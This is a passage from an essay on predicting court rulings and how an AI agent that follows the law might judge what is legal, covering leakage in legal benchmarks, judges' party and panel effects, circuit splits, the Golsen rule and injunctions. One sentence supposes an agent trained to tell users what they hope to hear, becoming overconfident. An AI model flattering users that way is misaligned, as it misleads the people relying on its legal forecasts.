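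Sometimes the text contains the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that a simple keyword search could identify the type of a Dutch court document 96% of the time, because the documents contain the name of their type. With those names hidden, one language model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

A model may also have read about a case during training. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on picking the correct holding of a cited case from five options. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models normally also see the passage that cites the case, and then they seem to rely little on memory, since replacing all case names and citations with invented ones lowered the specialised decision models' scores by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. But that passage helps a model work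 out the answer. A model asked to forecast an old ruling has less to reason from, so remembering the result would help it more.

The safest remedy is to test a model on rulings issued after its training. Stiglitz's base model qualifies because Meta released it in July 2024, before the test term began. He also used other language models to extract information from the briefs and transcripts. If any of those were trained on text about the 2024 term, some information about the results could have reached his model. He is now publishing forecasts before the Court rules, which removes the problem.

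The past outcomes a model learns from, called labels, can also be unreliable. Nobody knows how a court would have ruled on a case that settled, or whether a higher court would have agreed with a ruling that the loser didn't appeal. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tried nine ways of handling unappealed cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the choice substantially changed what their model predicted. Each method rests on an assumption nobody can check, for example that the higher court would always have agreed with the lower one. Before choosing the training data, an agent's developer therefore has to decide which court's rulings the agent will forecast.

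Human forecasts have a different weakness. Lera and colleagues note that lawyers and clients are overconfident about their own cases. A lawyer who predicts an 80% chance of winning may win only 60% of such cases. Taking sides can't fully explain poor forecasts, because Ruger's experts did badly even though they had no client in the cases they forecast. An agent could become overconfident too if it heard only its user's account of a dispute, or if its training rewarded it for telling users what they hoped to hear.

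### Questions nobody has briefed

The Supreme Court takes very few cases, only 4.1% of petitions from parties who pay the filing fee, according to Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks its docket. Stiglitz thinks these cases are probably the least predictable in the legal system, so forecasts of ordinary rulings should be more accurate than his. But a statute or binding precedent usually answers an ordinary question, so an agent needs forecasts mainly for unsettled questions, which are more like the cases the Supreme Court hears. The 61% that Lera and colleagues achieved in ordinary lawsuits doesn't resolve this, because their model also had to forecast settlements and disputed facts.

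An agent will also have much less information. By the time the Supreme Court decides a case, a lower court has explained its own decision, both sides have filed briefs and the justices have asked their questions. When Stiglitz retrained his model without the oral arguments, it got 40 cases right, one fewer than always guessing reversal. That version still had the briefs and the lower court's decision, and an agent asked whether its user may collect certain data tomorrow would usually have neither. The agent also couldn't use the most useful single fact about Supreme Court cases, that the Court usually reverses, because there would be no lower court decision to reverse and no comparable base rate for "illegal".

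A correct forecast may not answer the agent's question. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a lower court had cancelled a decision by the commission, a federal agency. The Supreme Court reversed because the party challenging the decision had no right to take the case to court. Anyone who forecast "reversed" was correct, but the Court did not decide whether the agency's decision was lawful. Forecasting contests have to simplify in similar ways. For *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2025), Good Judgment Open had forecasters predict whether the Court would let a group challenge a state's ballot rules, and it counted the answer as "No" if the Court did not rule that term.

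An agent has to predict whether a court would find some conduct illegal if someone sued over it. Alexander lists conditional questions like this among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Usually nobody sues, so there is no ruling to check the forecast against. A developer could find that an agent is well calibrated on decided cases and still not know whether its 90% forecasts would be right about 90% of the time for conduct that nobody sues over.

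Forecasts based on past decisions will also tend to miss changes in the law. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Thurgood Marshall, who argued against segregation, had doubted that a majority of justices was ready to abandon the old precedent, and Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast defeat. If people stop bringing cases that a model predicts they will lose, courts get fewer chances to reconsider old law. The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* quotes the justice as saying that successful AI forecasts show "we're way too predictable" and perhaps not open enough to new ideas.

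A more relevant test for an agent would use questions that appeals courts had just decided. The agent would receive the facts and the law as they stood when the parties acted, without briefs or a lower court's opinion, and would give a probability that the conduct was legal. The test would need hundreds of cases to tell a calibrated agent from an overconfident one. In twenty forecasts of 90%, a calibrated agent should be right about 18 times, and an agent whose true accuracy is 80% should be right about 16 times, a difference that could easily be luck. The federal appeals courts decide far more cases than the Supreme Court, and Stiglitz names them as the natural next step for his own model. The test would still cover only questions that somebody had thought worth taking to court.

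## Judges' politics and who sits on the panel

Stiglitz thinks the Supreme Court's most controversial cases were easy to forecast because the justices divided along familiar lines. One explanation for those lines is the *attitudinal model*, which the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth set out in 1993. In this model, justices vote for the policy result they prefer, and they can do so because they serve for life, choose their own cases and have no court above them. In a rival "strategic" account, justices have such preferences but sometimes vote against them, for example to keep a colleague's support.

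### Placing justices on a scale

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, turned the attitudinal model into a way to measure justices' policy preferences. For 3,450 cases from 1953 to 1999 in which the justices disagreed, they recorded whether each justice voted to reverse or uphold the lower court, but not what the cases were about.

Each justice has a position θ on a line, and so do the two possible results of a case. Call the result of upholding the lower court *a* and the result of reversing it *r*. A justice leans towards whichever result is closer. The strength of her preference for reversing is the difference between the two squared distances:

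(θ − *a*)² − (θ − *r*)² = *a*² − *r*² + 2(*r* − *a*)θ

The model adds a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, to the formula's result, and the justice votes to reverse if the total is above zero. If *a* is −0.25 and *r* is 0.25, the formula reduces to θ, the justice's position. The probability of a vote to reverse is then 84% for a justice at +1, 50% for a justice at 0, and 16% for a justice at −1.

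Nobody can observe these positions, so a computer estimates the ones that best fit the recorded votes. Justices who usually vote together get similar positions, and a justice's position can change from one term to the next. Martin and Quinn now publish scores for every justice since 1937.

A score summarises a justice's votes without explaining them. A justice who reads statutes literally, and whose readings happen to favour employers, will get a conservative score whatever she thinks of employers. The scores can also mislead when the mix of cases changes. Bailey points out in *Bridge Ideal Points* that they show the Court reaching a conservative peak in the early 1970s, around the time it legalised abortion and struck down the death penalty. He thinks the Court was still fairly liberal but voting on an unusually liberal set of cases.

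The bigger difficulty is that the method estimates *a* and *r* from the votes in the case itself. Before the ruling, a forecaster has to guess which result is the conservative one and how far apart the two results are. The justices' scores may not help at all on a technical question about filing deadlines.

A forecaster who expected the justices to split by party in every case would usually have been wrong in the 2025 term, which ended in 2026. According to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*, no justice dissented in 25 of the 57 argued decisions. The six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic ones in 13 decisions, which is 23% of the total and 41% of the divided ones. Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two justices who agreed least, were on the same side 52% of the time. The most common line-up in the 5–4 decisions put John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh with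 the three Democratic appointees. Language models predict too many party splits.

Such splits were still more common than usual. KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026) reports that they made up nearly 14% of decisions from 2020 to 2024, but only 9% in the 2024 term. The Court decides so few cases a year that a handful of disputes about presidential power or elections can change the figure a lot. The pattern is stronger in emergency applications, where the Court decides whether an order takes effect while a lawsuit continues. Vladeck's *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026) counts 133 such rulings by the full Court in the 2025 term and describes the divisions as uniformly ideological.

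### Party in the appeals courts

The reasons Segal and Spaeth gave apply less well to appeals judges, who must hear the cases that reach them and follow the Supreme Court. According to VoxEU's *The pervasive influence of political composition on circuit court decisions*, two D.C. Circuit judges, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, conceded that party was often correlated with votes at the Supreme Court but argued that it was irrelevant to most circuit court cases.

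Richard Revesz (1997) studied the D.C. Circuit's reviews of decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency. He found that judges' votes differed by the party of the president who had appointed them. The party of a judge's two colleagues on the panel predicted her vote better than her own party did.

Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller (1998) studied how the same court applied *Chevron* deference to agencies. They picked out cases in which following *Chevron* would give a result that the panel's majority probably disliked. In those cases, panels with judges from both parties followed it 62% of the time, while panels with judges from only one party followed it 33% of the time. Cross and Tiller suggested that the judge from the other party could act as a whistleblower, because her dissent could alert a higher court that the majority had ignored precedent.

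In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and three co-authors studied thousands of published decisions on many subjects. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 52% of the time and Republican appointees 40%. But the two groups hardly differed in criminal appeals, disputes over the limits of federal power, or claims that the government had taken private property. On abortion and the death penalty, a judge's own party affected her votes but her colleagues' party did not, perhaps because judges' views on these subjects are too firm for colleagues to change.

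The list of subjects where party makes no difference isn't fixed. An earlier study by Donald Songer and Sue Davis found a party difference in criminal appeals. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler 2026) cites more recent research that found no such difference among the Washington trial judges who handled prosecutions over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that judges will divide by party in a politically charged case.

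### What language models found in 440,000 opinions

Most of these studies needed people to read and classify the cases, which kept the samples small. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, used an open language model to classify every published opinion of the regional appeals courts from 1892 to 2025, about 440,000 opinions. The classification took a week and cost about $3,000.

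The researchers had the model identify the subject, the parties and the winner, then used a fixed table to classify the result as liberal or conservative. The table always counts a taxpayer's win against the tax authorities as conservative, for example. They didn't ask the model to classify results directly because its answers were inconsistent, and in some cases, such as an environmental group's successful challenge to a government regulation, either answer seems reasonable. Their method matched human coders' classification 82% of the time, compared with 62% for an earlier machine-learning system.

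Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler used the database to study more than 32,000 panels from 2017 to 2025. Appeals courts assign judges to panels roughly at random, so different kinds of panel in the same court and year should receive similar cases. The table shows their estimates, excluding judges appointed by Donald Trump.

| Panel | Conservative results | Conservative votes by its Republican appointees |
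|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 46% | |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 53% | 56% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 62% | 63% |
| Three Republican appointees | 68% | 68% |

The last column shows a *panel effect*, meaning that a judge votes differently depending on her two colleagues. A Republican appointee votes conservatively 68% of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees, but 56% of the time with two Democratic appointees.

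Part of this effect is judges going along with the majority. Across the whole database, judges on single-party panels dissented in about 2% of the cases whose result went against their party's usual direction. When both colleagues came from the other party, they dissented in about 5% of such cases. Even 5% is low for judges who supposedly vote their preferences, and it fits the dissent aversion that Epstein, Landes and Posner described.

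But colleagues seem to affect the result too. Putting one Republican appointee on an otherwise Democratic panel raises the share of conservative results by about seven percentage points, although the other two judges can always outvote her. Changing which party has the majority has only a slightly larger effect, about nine points. The outvoted judge may persuade her colleagues, win a compromise or make them fear a dissent, but the figures alone don't show which.

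Panels with Trump's appointees produced about the same results as panels with other Republican appointees. When sitting with two Democratic appointees, Trump's appointees were about four percentage points more likely than other Republican appointees to vote conservatively, because they dissented more.

The gap between 46% and 68% means that all-Democratic and all-Republican panels would decide at least 22% of the same published cases differently, by Fischman's reasoning about pairs of judges. The true gap may be larger, because random mistakes in classifying results would make the two kinds of panel look more alike. But published opinions are not typical. Cohen (2024) examined more than 550,000 cases, including unpublished ones, in which one side seemed weaker than the other, such as a person suing a company. All-Democratic panels favoured the weaker side about seven percentage points more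 often than all-Republican ones. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec repeated the analysis with only published cases, over a longer period, the difference was about 11 points. This is some evidence that party matters less in routine cases.

### Forecasting before the draw

Suppose an appeals court has 29 judges, the number of seats on the Ninth Circuit. Presidents of one party appointed 16 and presidents of the other party appointed 13. The court draws a panel of three at random, which it can do in 3,654 ways. All three judges come from the group of 16 in 560 of these panels, and exactly two do in another 1,560. The larger group therefore has a majority on 2,120 panels, or 58%.

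If such panels favour a certain kind of claim 60% of the time and other panels favour it 45% of the time, the forecast before the draw is

0.58 × 60% + 0.42 × 45% ≈ 54%.

Once the court announces the panel, the forecast becomes either 60% or 45%. Before the announcement, an agent that permits whatever a court would probably uphold would have allowed conduct that depends on this claim. If the forecast falls to 45%, the agent would have to forbid the same conduct, even though no statute or precedent had changed.

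The example simplifies the evidence, since panels with the same majority also rule differently depending on whether they include a member from the other party. Real panels can also include retired judges who still hear cases and visiting judges from other courts.

### Whether an agent should use the judges' identities

Holmes's bad man would certainly want to know who was on the panel. If law is a prophecy of what courts will do in fact, a forecaster who knows the panel and still answers 54% is giving a number she has reason to think is wrong. Leaving the judges out of the forecast keeps that information from people who can't afford a lawyer who knows them, without making the court any less political.

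The opposing view is that an agent that permits an act because of who the judges are is following people rather than law. It would treat two users differently for identical conduct because of a random draw of judges. It would also resemble the players in Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

How strong this point is depends partly on what a judge's party indicates. City Journal, a magazine published by a conservative think tank, argues that the justices disagree about how to read legal texts and that a political account of the Court misses this. If so, party is partly a proxy for methods of interpretation, which are legal reasons and fair to consider. But that can't be the whole explanation, because judges in Cross and Tiller's study were much more likely to apply the *Chevron* test when a colleague from the other party was on the panel, even though the test bound every panel. It is hard to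 see how a theory of interpretation could justify that difference.

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the forecast is for. A client whose appeal is already before a panel needs the 45% figure to decide whether to settle, and an agent advising her should give it. An agent deciding whether its own action would be lawful faces a different question. It already has to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, and although drawing a favorable panel isn't corrupt, it is no more of a reason to think the action lawful.

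A middle position is to forecast the court as an institution and ignore which judges are drawn for the panel, which gives 54% in the example. This usually loses no accuracy, because an agent normally acts before anyone has sued, when no panel exists. It would also remain possible in France, which bans the profiling of individual judges.

The position needs a more exact definition, because "the court as an institution" could mean the average of all possible panels or the full court sitting together, and the two can differ. Suppose panels with a majority from the 16 would uphold some practice 55% of the time and other panels 35% of the time. If the average across panels is 47%, the practice is probably unlawful. If the full court would rule like a panel with the same majority, the figure is 55%, and the practice is probably lawful. The full court better represents the institution, since its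 rulings bind later panels. But it hears few cases, so a forecaster has far less evidence about it, and a panel's ruling will usually stand.

Ignoring which judges are drawn for the panel also doesn't remove politics from the forecast. If two of the 16 judges retired and a president of the other party replaced them, the average in the original example would fall from 54% to 52%. Appointments would still change what the agent regards as lawful, but slowly, and equally for everyone in the circuit. Deleting judges' names from the training data wouldn't remove the remaining political influence either. Lu and Chen, in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, found modest but consistent partisan differences in how appeals judges write and which precedents they cite, so a model could pick up much of the same information from the opinions.

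An agent can also use the judges' politics to test whether the law is settled. Suppose it forecasts a 61% chance that a court would find one practice legal, whichever party has the majority on the panel. For another practice, the forecast is 90% with one party in the majority and 20% with the other. If the first party has 16 judges on the court and the second has 13, the forecast for each practice averages 61% across the possible panels. But the second result depends heavily on which judges hear the case, and the agent should tell its user so instead of reporting that the practice is probably legal. Agreement between the two forecasts doesn't show that the law is clear, because judges from both parties can be equally unsure about a new question.

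## Federal law that differs from region to region

One federal circuit's decisions don't bind another, so until the Supreme Court rules on a question, the same sentence of a federal statute can permit something in Texas and forbid it in California. An agent that correctly predicts how one circuit would rule therefore knows the answer only for that circuit.

### How disagreements become fixed

In every circuit, the first published decision by a three-judge panel on a question generally binds all later panels. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) calls this the "law of the circuit" doctrine. Normally only the full court, the Supreme Court or new legislation can undo the decision.

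Circuits can split even when their judges' politics don't differ, because courts draw panels at random and one draw can decide a region's law for decades. In the earlier example of a court with 29 judges, the chance of drawing a panel that would favour a certain claim was 54%. If two circuits had that same mix of judges and decided the question independently, they would reach opposite results about half the time (2 × 0.54 × 0.46 ≈ 50%). The real figure would be lower, because the second court reads the first one's opinion and may find it persuasive.

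The Supreme Court can't resolve all of these disagreements. It decides fewer than 70 argued cases a year, while the 12 regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress rarely steps in. By one count, it passed 65 laws between 1990 and 1998 that overruled or adopted an appeals court decision. A trial judge usually can't impose one answer on the whole country either, because the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in 2025.

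### Counting splits

The Congressional Research Service lists 97 decisions from 2025 that created or widened a circuit split and still stood in July 2026, 28 of them in criminal law. Its equivalent report for 2024, *The United States Courts of Appeals*, listed 84. Both lists come from a series on decisions of interest to Congress, and the 2025 list includes only cases in which the judges acknowledged the split, so the full number is probably higher.

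The Supreme Court leaves most circuit splits unresolved. In *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, Beim and Rader (2019) traced splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and found that the Court resolved a third of them, all within three years. The others kept producing lawsuits, and their chance of being resolved did not rise with time. According to *Which Splits?*, a study of how the Court chooses among conflicts, Beim and Rader also found that splits about economic activity were about 31% more likely to be resolved than splits about criminal procedure. An agent that encounters a five-year-old split should therefore expect it to continue. The Court has also been taking fewer cases, so the share it resolves may now be below a third.

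These figures are inexact. Bruhl (2014), in *Measuring Circuit Splits*, warns that measures of how the Supreme Court resolves conflicts are imprecise, may rest on biased samples, and perhaps can never be precise. Nobody keeps an official register of splits. The Court's opinions mention splits inconsistently, and the parties' briefs sometimes reveal different ones, according to a review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell of another article by Bruhl. The share of the Court's cases that involve a split is also uncertain. *Which Splits?* puts it at about half, while the Congressional Research Service says it is often around 70%.

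Lawyers also have a reason to exaggerate conflicts between courts, because a split makes the Supreme Court more likely to take a case. *Resolving Circuit Splits*, an essay from Yale Law School, quotes figures from Epstein and colleagues (2012) on petitions from the 1986 to 1993 terms. More than half alleged a conflict, but the justices' law clerks thought only 14% of those conflicts were genuine. A researcher who counted every alleged conflict would find far more splits than one who relied on the clerks, and would conclude that the Court resolves a much smaller share.

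### A national court that follows the regions

The US Tax Court hears disputes from across the country between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service, but appeals from its decisions go to the regional circuits. In 1957 it decided that a national court should apply one interpretation everywhere. If an appeals court reversed a decision and the Tax Court remained unconvinced, the Tax Court would follow "its own honest beliefs" until the Supreme Court ruled, as it later recalled in *Bradford v. Commissioner*.

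In 1970, in *Golsen v. Commissioner*, the U.S. Tax Court gave up its practice of applying its own view of the law even where the circuit that would hear the appeal had ruled otherwise. Jack Golsen, an Oklahoma businessman, had borrowed from a life insurance company to pay premiums to the same company, and wanted to deduct the interest. The federal appeals court for Oklahoma had already rejected such a deduction. The Tax Court agreed with that decision, but added that it would have had to follow it even if it had disagreed. Under the Golsen rule, the Tax Court follows a decision that is "squarely in point" from the circuit that would hear the appeal. In other circuits it applies its own view.

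The rule is based on a prediction of reversal. In *Lardas v. Commissioner* (1992), quoted in Freeman's *The Golsen Rule*, a tax lawyer's guide, the Tax Court said that it had the authority to contradict an appeals court, but that doing so would be "futile and wasteful" where it would surely be reversed. An AI agent that treated predicted rulings as law would do something similar, but the Tax Court defers only when the prediction is almost certain. It didn't defer in *Lardas* itself because it couldn't tell which of three possible holdings the appeals court had adopted.

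Two decisions from August 2026 show how the rule works. A taxpayer has 90 days after the IRS mails a notice of unpaid tax to challenge it in the Tax Court. In *Maniktala v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), a couple received their notice almost four months after the deadline and filed ten days later. The Eighth Circuit held that the Tax Court may excuse a late filing for good reason and told it to consider whether the couple had one. Six days after that decision, the First Circuit held in *Kyick Holdings, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue Service* (2026) that the Tax Court may never excuse a late filing. In that case, the post office had returned a company's notice to the IRS, and the company filed eleven days after it received a copy.

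| Circuit that would hear the appeal | What happens to a late petition |
|---|---|
| Second, Third, Sixth, Eighth | The Tax Court may excuse the delay |
| First | The Tax Court must dismiss it |
| Seventh, Ninth | Older circuit decisions require dismissal |
| Circuits that have not ruled | The Tax Court's own view requires dismissal |

Freeman attributes the First Circuit's answer partly to a 2026 Supreme Court decision that the earlier circuits didn't have. The Second, Third and Sixth Circuits did rule without it, but the Eighth Circuit cited it and still allowed late petitions.

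Both the Golsen rule and the court's 1957 position treat taxpayers unequally. Under Golsen, a national court gives different answers to people in identical situations, which the 1957 position was meant to avoid. The case can depend on where the taxpayer lives on the day of filing, which also gives people a reason to move. Under the 1957 position, a taxpayer whose circuit had already ruled in her favour would still lose in the Tax Court, and would benefit from that ruling only if she could afford an appeal.

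Five appeals courts have now rejected the Tax Court's view that it has no power to hear a late petition, and four of them let it excuse the delay. Because the Golsen rule binds the Tax Court only to the precedent of the circuit that would hear the appeal, a taxpayer in a circuit that has not ruled may still have to appeal to get the same chance. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Tax Court's Rigid Deadline Stance Cracks With Appellate Pressure* reported that tax lawyers thought the Tax Court might reconsider its view. The Golsen rule is meant to avoid decisions that would be reversed on appeal, so its rationale fails for small tax cases, which nobody can appeal.

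### Agencies that keep arguing

A federal agency that loses in one circuit may obey the decision there but refuse to follow it elsewhere. Lawyers call this *nonacquiescence*. The IRS, for example, lost on the 90-day deadline in the Third Circuit in 2023 and in the Second and Sixth in 2025, but kept making the same argument in the Eighth and the First.

The Supreme Court gave agencies room to do this in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). It held that the government may argue a legal point again after losing it to someone else, partly because otherwise the first court to rule would settle the question for everyone. The deadline dispute partly supports that reasoning, since the IRS kept litigating and this led to an answer in the First Circuit that no earlier court had given. But some people must fight for something that taxpayers in other states already have, and many will give up.

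Nonacquiescence is much harder to defend inside the circuit that ruled. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration refused to apply Ninth Circuit decisions on ending disability benefits even to people who lived in that circuit. People who didn't sue lost their benefits under a standard the court had rejected, though those who sued could get them back. A law-following agent that processed claims for the agency would have had to refuse to apply that standard in California, but could have applied it in a circuit that had not ruled.

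Agencies sometimes announce their position. In May 2026, according to the law firm Venable (2026), the IRS issued a notice about a Tax Court decision on deadlines after disasters. The IRS said it would not accept any interpretation that extended the mandatory relief beyond 60 days. Such a notice is good evidence of whom the IRS will pursue but weak evidence of how a court would rule, especially since *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' interpretations.

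### The phone companies' fines

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined four phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) gives the amounts as roughly $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. A company that receives such an order can pay and ask an appeals court to review the order without a jury. It can also refuse to pay and get a full jury trial if the Justice Department sues.

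All four companies paid their fines and challenged them in federal appeals courts. They argued, among other things, that the FCC had violated their constitutional right to a jury. Their best precedent was *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had stopped another agency from imposing fraud penalties through in-house hearings. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T and cancelled its fine, reasoning that by the time a jury heard the case, the agency would already have found the facts and imposed the punishment. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's fine and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other two, because a company that refused to pay could still have a jury trial.

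The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases together, and on June 4 it ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the fines were not binding. The FCC can't collect them itself, they earn no interest, and the agency can't hold an unpaid order against a company unless a court has ordered payment. The ruling reversed the Fifth Circuit, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026).

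The companies had therefore paid fines they were free to ignore until a jury ruled against them. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about the right to a jury but dissented because he would have given the money back. He thought the companies had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

The case was also hard to predict. The Court usually reverses, but here it was reviewing two opposite decisions, so that tendency favoured neither side. Two of the three circuits had sided with the FCC, while the most recent Supreme Court precedent seemed to favour the companies. An agent in the Fifth Circuit could not have used any of this to determine whether a phone company may share location data. The circuits disagreed about how the government may punish a violation, so the Fifth Circuit's decision did not make the underlying conduct legal.

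### One agent in several circuits

The Tax Court at least knows which circuit would hear an appeal. An AI agent often won't. Suppose a user in Texas asks an agent running on a server in Virginia to share a marketing list that includes a woman in California. A federal statute forbids disclosing "personal information" without consent, and the list contains email addresses in scrambled form. In this invented example, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has held that scrambled addresses count as personal information. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has held that they don't, and the Fourth, which covers Virginia, has not ruled. (Circuits have disagreed in a similar way about the federal law on computer access.)

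A federal court follows its own circuit's interpretation of a federal statute even if some of the events took place elsewhere. So the outcome depends on where the woman sues, and she may be able to choose. The server's location is the least convincing guide, because a cloud company may move the work to another state overnight to save electricity.

The agent could obey the strictest circuit, which here means refusing. That protects the user wherever the lawsuit takes place, but it lets one panel set the rule for the whole country, even if every other circuit disagrees. It also tends to make the agent follow courts' mistakes. Suppose a practice is lawful, and each of the 12 regional circuits has an independent 10% chance of wrongly forbidding it. The chance that at least one would forbid it is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. In the FCC dispute, an agent working for the commission would have followed the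 Fifth Circuit and stopped issuing fines nationwide, although the Supreme Court later upheld them 8–1. Sometimes no circuit is the strictest, as when one court requires a disclosure that another forbids.

Following the law of the circuit where a lawsuit is most likely would resemble the Golsen rule. But the Tax Court applies that rule after somebody has sued, and a statute determines where the appeal will go. The agent would have to guess who might sue and where, which would bring back uncertainty about enforcement that has no bearing on whether an act is legal. Users could also exploit this approach. For example, a company could require its customers to sue in Texas, or remove only the Californians who can afford lawyers from the list.

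An agent that forecast the Supreme Court's answer would apply one standard everywhere, which fits the Court's view that each statute has a single best meaning. But an agent that is 70% confident the justices would side with the Fifth Circuit might share the list. If the woman then sues in California, the trial judge must follow the Ninth Circuit, and the user will probably lose. The Supreme Court may never take up the question. The agent would also have ignored settled law in California because of a forecast with a 30% chance of being wrong.

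The number of circuits on each side is a poor basis for that forecast. If each circuit independently has a 60% chance of finding the right answer, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a four-to-one split gives the majority a 77% chance of being right. If three of the four majority circuits followed the first, the split is really one against one, and the chance is 50%. The Jotwell review describes a Fifth Circuit panel that read a statute differently from several other circuits because of a detail in its wording. The full court overturned the panel's decision because the judges cared more about uniform law than about whether the panel was right. Bruhl found some evidence that the Supreme Court tends to side with a lopsided majority of circuits, but also a number of cases in which it sided with the minority.

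The Golsen rule suggests a partial answer. If everyone involved is in one circuit and that circuit has ruled, the agent should follow the ruling, even if it expects the Supreme Court to disagree. If no relevant circuit has ruled, the agent has to predict how the courts would rule. The Tax Court expressly left open what to do when a case involves taxpayers from different circuits, and the agent faces that problem here.

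Sometimes the agent can divide the task. It could remove Californians from the marketing list and share the rest, just as a company may have different procedures in different states. If it can't, there is a good case for following the law of the affected person's circuit, because the user chose to involve that person, who didn't choose to deal with the user. This works when only one person is affected, but if the list can't be divided and includes people from every state, the agent would have to follow the strictest circuit's law.

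## When a later ruling changes the law for earlier conduct

Courts usually apply a new ruling to things people did before it. A company that followed its lawyers' reading of a vague statute in 2023 can therefore lose under a decision issued in 2026. Judges also make temporary orders during a lawsuit, and higher courts sometimes lift them, so what people are allowed to do can change several times before the courts reach a final decision.

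### Orders made while a case is pending

A party that can't wait for the end of a lawsuit may ask for a *preliminary injunction*, a court order that commands or forbids conduct while the case continues. Amazon obtained one against the AI company Perplexity in a dispute over a shopping agent. In federal court, the party has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. An appeals court can suspend the order with a *stay*, after applying a similar test, or *vacate* (cancel) it.

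A judge who grants a preliminary injunction is partly predicting her own final ruling, with less evidence and argument than she will have later. Her prediction helps others predict how courts will rule, though it is weaker evidence than a final judgment. A refusal is harder to interpret, because she may think the claim is strong but that money could compensate for the harm.

Courts sometimes decide whether to stay a rule almost entirely by predicting whether the challenge to it will succeed. In January 2022 the Supreme Court stayed a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. The government expected the rule to save more than 6,500 lives, but the justices said it was not their role "to weigh such tradeoffs". *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (Brooks, 2023) calls this ending startling. The stay was good evidence of how the Court read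 the statute, because the justices declined to base it on anything else.

### Obeying an order that is wrong

In April 1963, a state judge in Birmingham, Alabama, ordered civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., not to march without a city permit. They marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced eight of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine each. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the sentences by five votes to four. Under what lawyers call the *collateral bar* rule, the marchers could not argue in their defence that the order was unconstitutional, because they should have asked a court to lift it before disobeying it.

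Two years later, the Court held that the city's permit ordinance was unconstitutional as written. It overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the eight, for breaking the ordinance on Good Friday, but his sentence for disobeying the judge that day still stood.

The justices suggested in *Walker* that the result might differ if an order were "transparently invalid", or if the courts had frustrated an attempt to challenge it. Outside such cases, an AI agent whose user is under a court order can't treat a forecast of reversal as permission to disobey, even if it is 99% confident. The agent has to help the user comply and, if the user wishes, ask for a stay. The user also can't have someone else do the forbidden act, because an injunction binds people who act for the defendant. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Issuing Injunctions in First Amendment Cases*, an injunction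 against a public official binds the office too, so a successor must obey it.

### Relying on an order that a court later lifts

Injunctions often forbid officials to enforce a statute. People may then do what the statute prohibits, and it is unclear whether the government can punish them for it if a higher court lifts the injunction.

The Supreme Court came close to deciding this in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). MITE wanted to buy all the shares of another company, and an Illinois statute required it to register the offer with the state first. On February 2, 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the statute against MITE. Three days later, MITE published its offer in the *Wall Street Journal* without registering it. The judge then held the statute unconstitutional, but the state appealed and threatened to seek penalties if it won. The state lost, so the Court never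 had to decide whether the injunction would have protected MITE from those penalties.

Two justices discussed the point anyway. John Paul Stevens thought that federal judges had no power to excuse people from a valid law. He noted that a preliminary injunction rests only on a probability of success, and that everyone who wins in a trial court knows the decision may be reversed on appeal. Thurgood Marshall thought that a preliminary injunction should normally give people permanent protection for whatever they do while it lasts. He wrote that someone deciding whether to risk heavy penalties "will take little solace from temporary immunity".

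Amar (2003), in *The Partial Birth Abortion Ban Act, Part Two*, found a gap in each position. Stevens's reasoning seems to have no limit. Even the Supreme Court can overrule itself, so people might be open to prosecution for relying on the Court's own earlier decision. Marshall never explained where judges get the power to grant immunity under a statute that turns out to be valid.

Mitchell (2018), in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy*, agreed with Stevens and went further. In his view, a court that "strikes down" a statute only declines to enforce it and orders officials to do the same, so the statute stays on the books. He compares an injunction to a president's decision not to enforce a law, which pardons nobody and which a later president can reverse. Once the injunction is lifted, he argues, officials can pursue people who violated the statute while the injunction was in force. He suggests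 that governments announce this in advance, because the threat alone may make people obey a statute that a court has blocked. He also advises legislatures to remove time limits on enforcement and to rule out the defence that a person relied on a court decision.

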